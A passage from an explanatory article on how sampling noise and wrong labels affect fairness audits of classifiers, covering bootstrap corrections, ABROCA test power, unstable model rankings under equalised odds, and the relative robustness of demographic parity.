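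Many auditors estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping: they repeatedly sample from the test set with replacement and recalculate the metric each time. This resampling adds more chance error, so the correction for chance error has to be almost twice as large. In a simulation of 100 groups with identical true performance and an average of 50 people each, the 95% bootstrap intervals never included the true variance between groups, which was zero, with either no correction or the single correction. With the double correction, the intervals included it more than 99% of the time.

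They also tested an income model on the Adult data, with five race groups and eight age groups. Without the correction, the true positive rate appeared to vary significantly by race and age. With the double correction, the data were consistent with no variation. The correction made a particularly large difference to the true positive rate, as expected from its larger standard errors. But this doesn't show that the model was equally good at finding high earners in every group, because the oldest age group had only about 15 people in the test set, far too few to tell.

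### The power of ABROCA

ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves, also ignores the direction of differences. In the simulations for *ABROCA Distributions For Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, two groups with identical true curves had a median ABROCA of 0.08 with 100 people in the test set, 0.04 with 500 and 0.03 with 1,000. These chance values were larger when one group or one outcome was much rarer than the other.

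An auditor can allow for this by shuffling the group labels many times and checking how often the shuffled data produce an ABROCA as large as the real one. Borchers (2025) measured the power of this test in *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*. With 1,000 people split equally between two groups, power reached the conventional 80% target only if the true AUROC gap was at least 0.1. Detecting a gap of 0.05 often took well over 2,000 people. When 90% of people were in one group or had the same outcome, power was low even for a gap of 0.1 in a test set of 2,000.

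Borchers didn't run the same test on equalised odds, so the results don't show which metric has more power. But ABROCA would miss the shifted scores described earlier even with a very large test set.

### Choosing between models

Noise also affects which model looks fairest. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, found that nine articles had prepared the same bank marketing data in seven ways. The articles differed in which of two versions of the dataset they used, whether they chose age, job or marital status as the sensitive attribute, and how they divided people into groups. The researchers trained 13 models on the data prepared in each of the seven ways, then ranked them by equalised odds difference and by F1 score, which combines the true positive rate and positive predictive value.

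The F1 rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. The equalised odds rankings had an average correlation of 0.04, so the fairest model in one version could be among the least fair in another. Demographic parity rankings were unstable too, but less so. Simson and colleagues attribute this difference to sample size, because selection rates use the whole test set and true positive rates use only the positives. Within each version, the highest and lowest equalised odds differences were 0.10 apart on average, so modest chance errors could easily reorder the models.

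Noise is probably not the only cause. A model that treats age groups alike may not treat married and single people alike, so some of the rankings should differ. The comparison with F1 also exaggerates the instability of fairness metrics, since F1 doesn't depend on how researchers define the groups. But both fairness metrics faced the same changes, so the greater stability of demographic parity is still informative. (The formula printed for the equalised odds difference includes only true positive rates, which would make it the equal opportunity difference.)

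A stable ranking can still be wrong for the auditor's purpose. Demographic parity would consistently rank Model B above Model A, even if the auditor wanted the model with the smallest accuracy gap.

### When the labels may be wrong

A larger test set reduces chance errors but doesn't correct wrong labels. As in the earlier example of biased loan records, wrong labels can distort the accuracy gap and equalised odds but not the demographic parity difference.

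Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, studied three ways in which data can mislead an auditor:

- Proxy label bias occurs when the recorded outcome differs from the one that matters. A company may want to predict how good employees are but have only their managers' performance reviews.
- Selection bias occurs when the data leave out some of the people who matter. A bank knows whether borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have.
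- Extra-classificatory policy bias occurs when an organisation's other decisions affect the outcome. A bank that charges one group higher interest makes that group more likely to default.

Researchers trained models on 14 common fairness datasets and set a limit on the size of each bias, such as the share of labels that could be wrong. They then searched for the largest value of each metric that was consistent with the data and the limit. On average, demographic parity was the most robust metric. The gaps in false positive and false negative rate were less robust, followed by equalised odds, which takes the larger of the two. Predictive parity was the most fragile.

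Small biases in the data could make a metric useless. For a model trained to satisfy equalised odds on the Adult data, the researchers allowed 5% of labels to be wrong and 5% of the population to be missing. The equalised odds difference could then be as high as 1, its maximum. This worst case assumes that the errors fall on exactly the people who make the metric most misleading, so real errors may distort it much less.

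Fawkes and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the metrics varies between datasets. In some, including the German credit and law school data, the gap in false negative rate was among the most fragile. The first example in this section helps to explain why. In each group of 500, the model selects 40 of the 50 positives and 60 of the 450 negatives. All the gaps are zero on the recorded labels, but suppose up to 10 labels in each group are wrong.

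| Metric | Gap with recorded labels | Largest possible true gap |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy gap | 0 | 0.04 |
| Gap in positive predictive value | 0 | 0.20 |
| Equalised odds difference | 0 | 0.33 |

Ten wrong labels matter little among 500 people, more among the 100 people the model selects, and most among the 50 positives, so equalised odds is more sensitive to wrong labels here than predictive parity. If the model selected very few people, predictive parity could be the more sensitive of the two.

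The effect on a metric also depends on which labels are wrong. In the COMPAS data, some people who reoffended are labelled as non-reoffenders because the police never caught them. Fawkes and colleagues prove that the false negative rate calculated from these labels is correct if the recorded reoffenders in each group are a random sample of all its reoffenders. The false positive rate is still wrong, because some people counted as false positives did reoffend. If reoffenders with high scores are more likely to be caught, the false negative rate is wrong too.

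### Robustness is not detection

Demographic parity is robust to wrong labels because it ignores them, but for the same reason it can't detect an accuracy gap. The company that picked its second group of employees at random hired 50 people from each group. Its demographic parity difference would be zero whether 25 or 45 of the second group's hires were qualified. The two cases differ only in the true labels, so any metric that can distinguish them must use labels and can be misled by wrong ones.

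Wrong labels also upset the balance between the two kinds of difference that equalised odds detects. Suppose a share e of labels is wrong at random, regardless of group, true outcome or prediction. The measured accuracy gap is then 1 − 2e times the true gap, because a wrong label makes a correct prediction look like a mistake and a mistake look correct. The selection-rate gap doesn't change. At a base rate of one half:

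measured equalised odds difference = (1 − 2e) × |accuracy gap| + |selection-rate gap|

In the earlier lending example, Models 1 and 2 both had an equalised odds difference of 0.20, Model 1 because of an accuracy gap and Model 2 because of a selection-rate gap. If 10% of the labels were wrong at random, the measured difference would fall to 0.16 for Model 1 but stay at 0.20 for Model 2. An auditor with imperfect labels is therefore more likely to underestimate an accuracy gap than a selection-rate gap, even with a metric that in theory responds equally to both.
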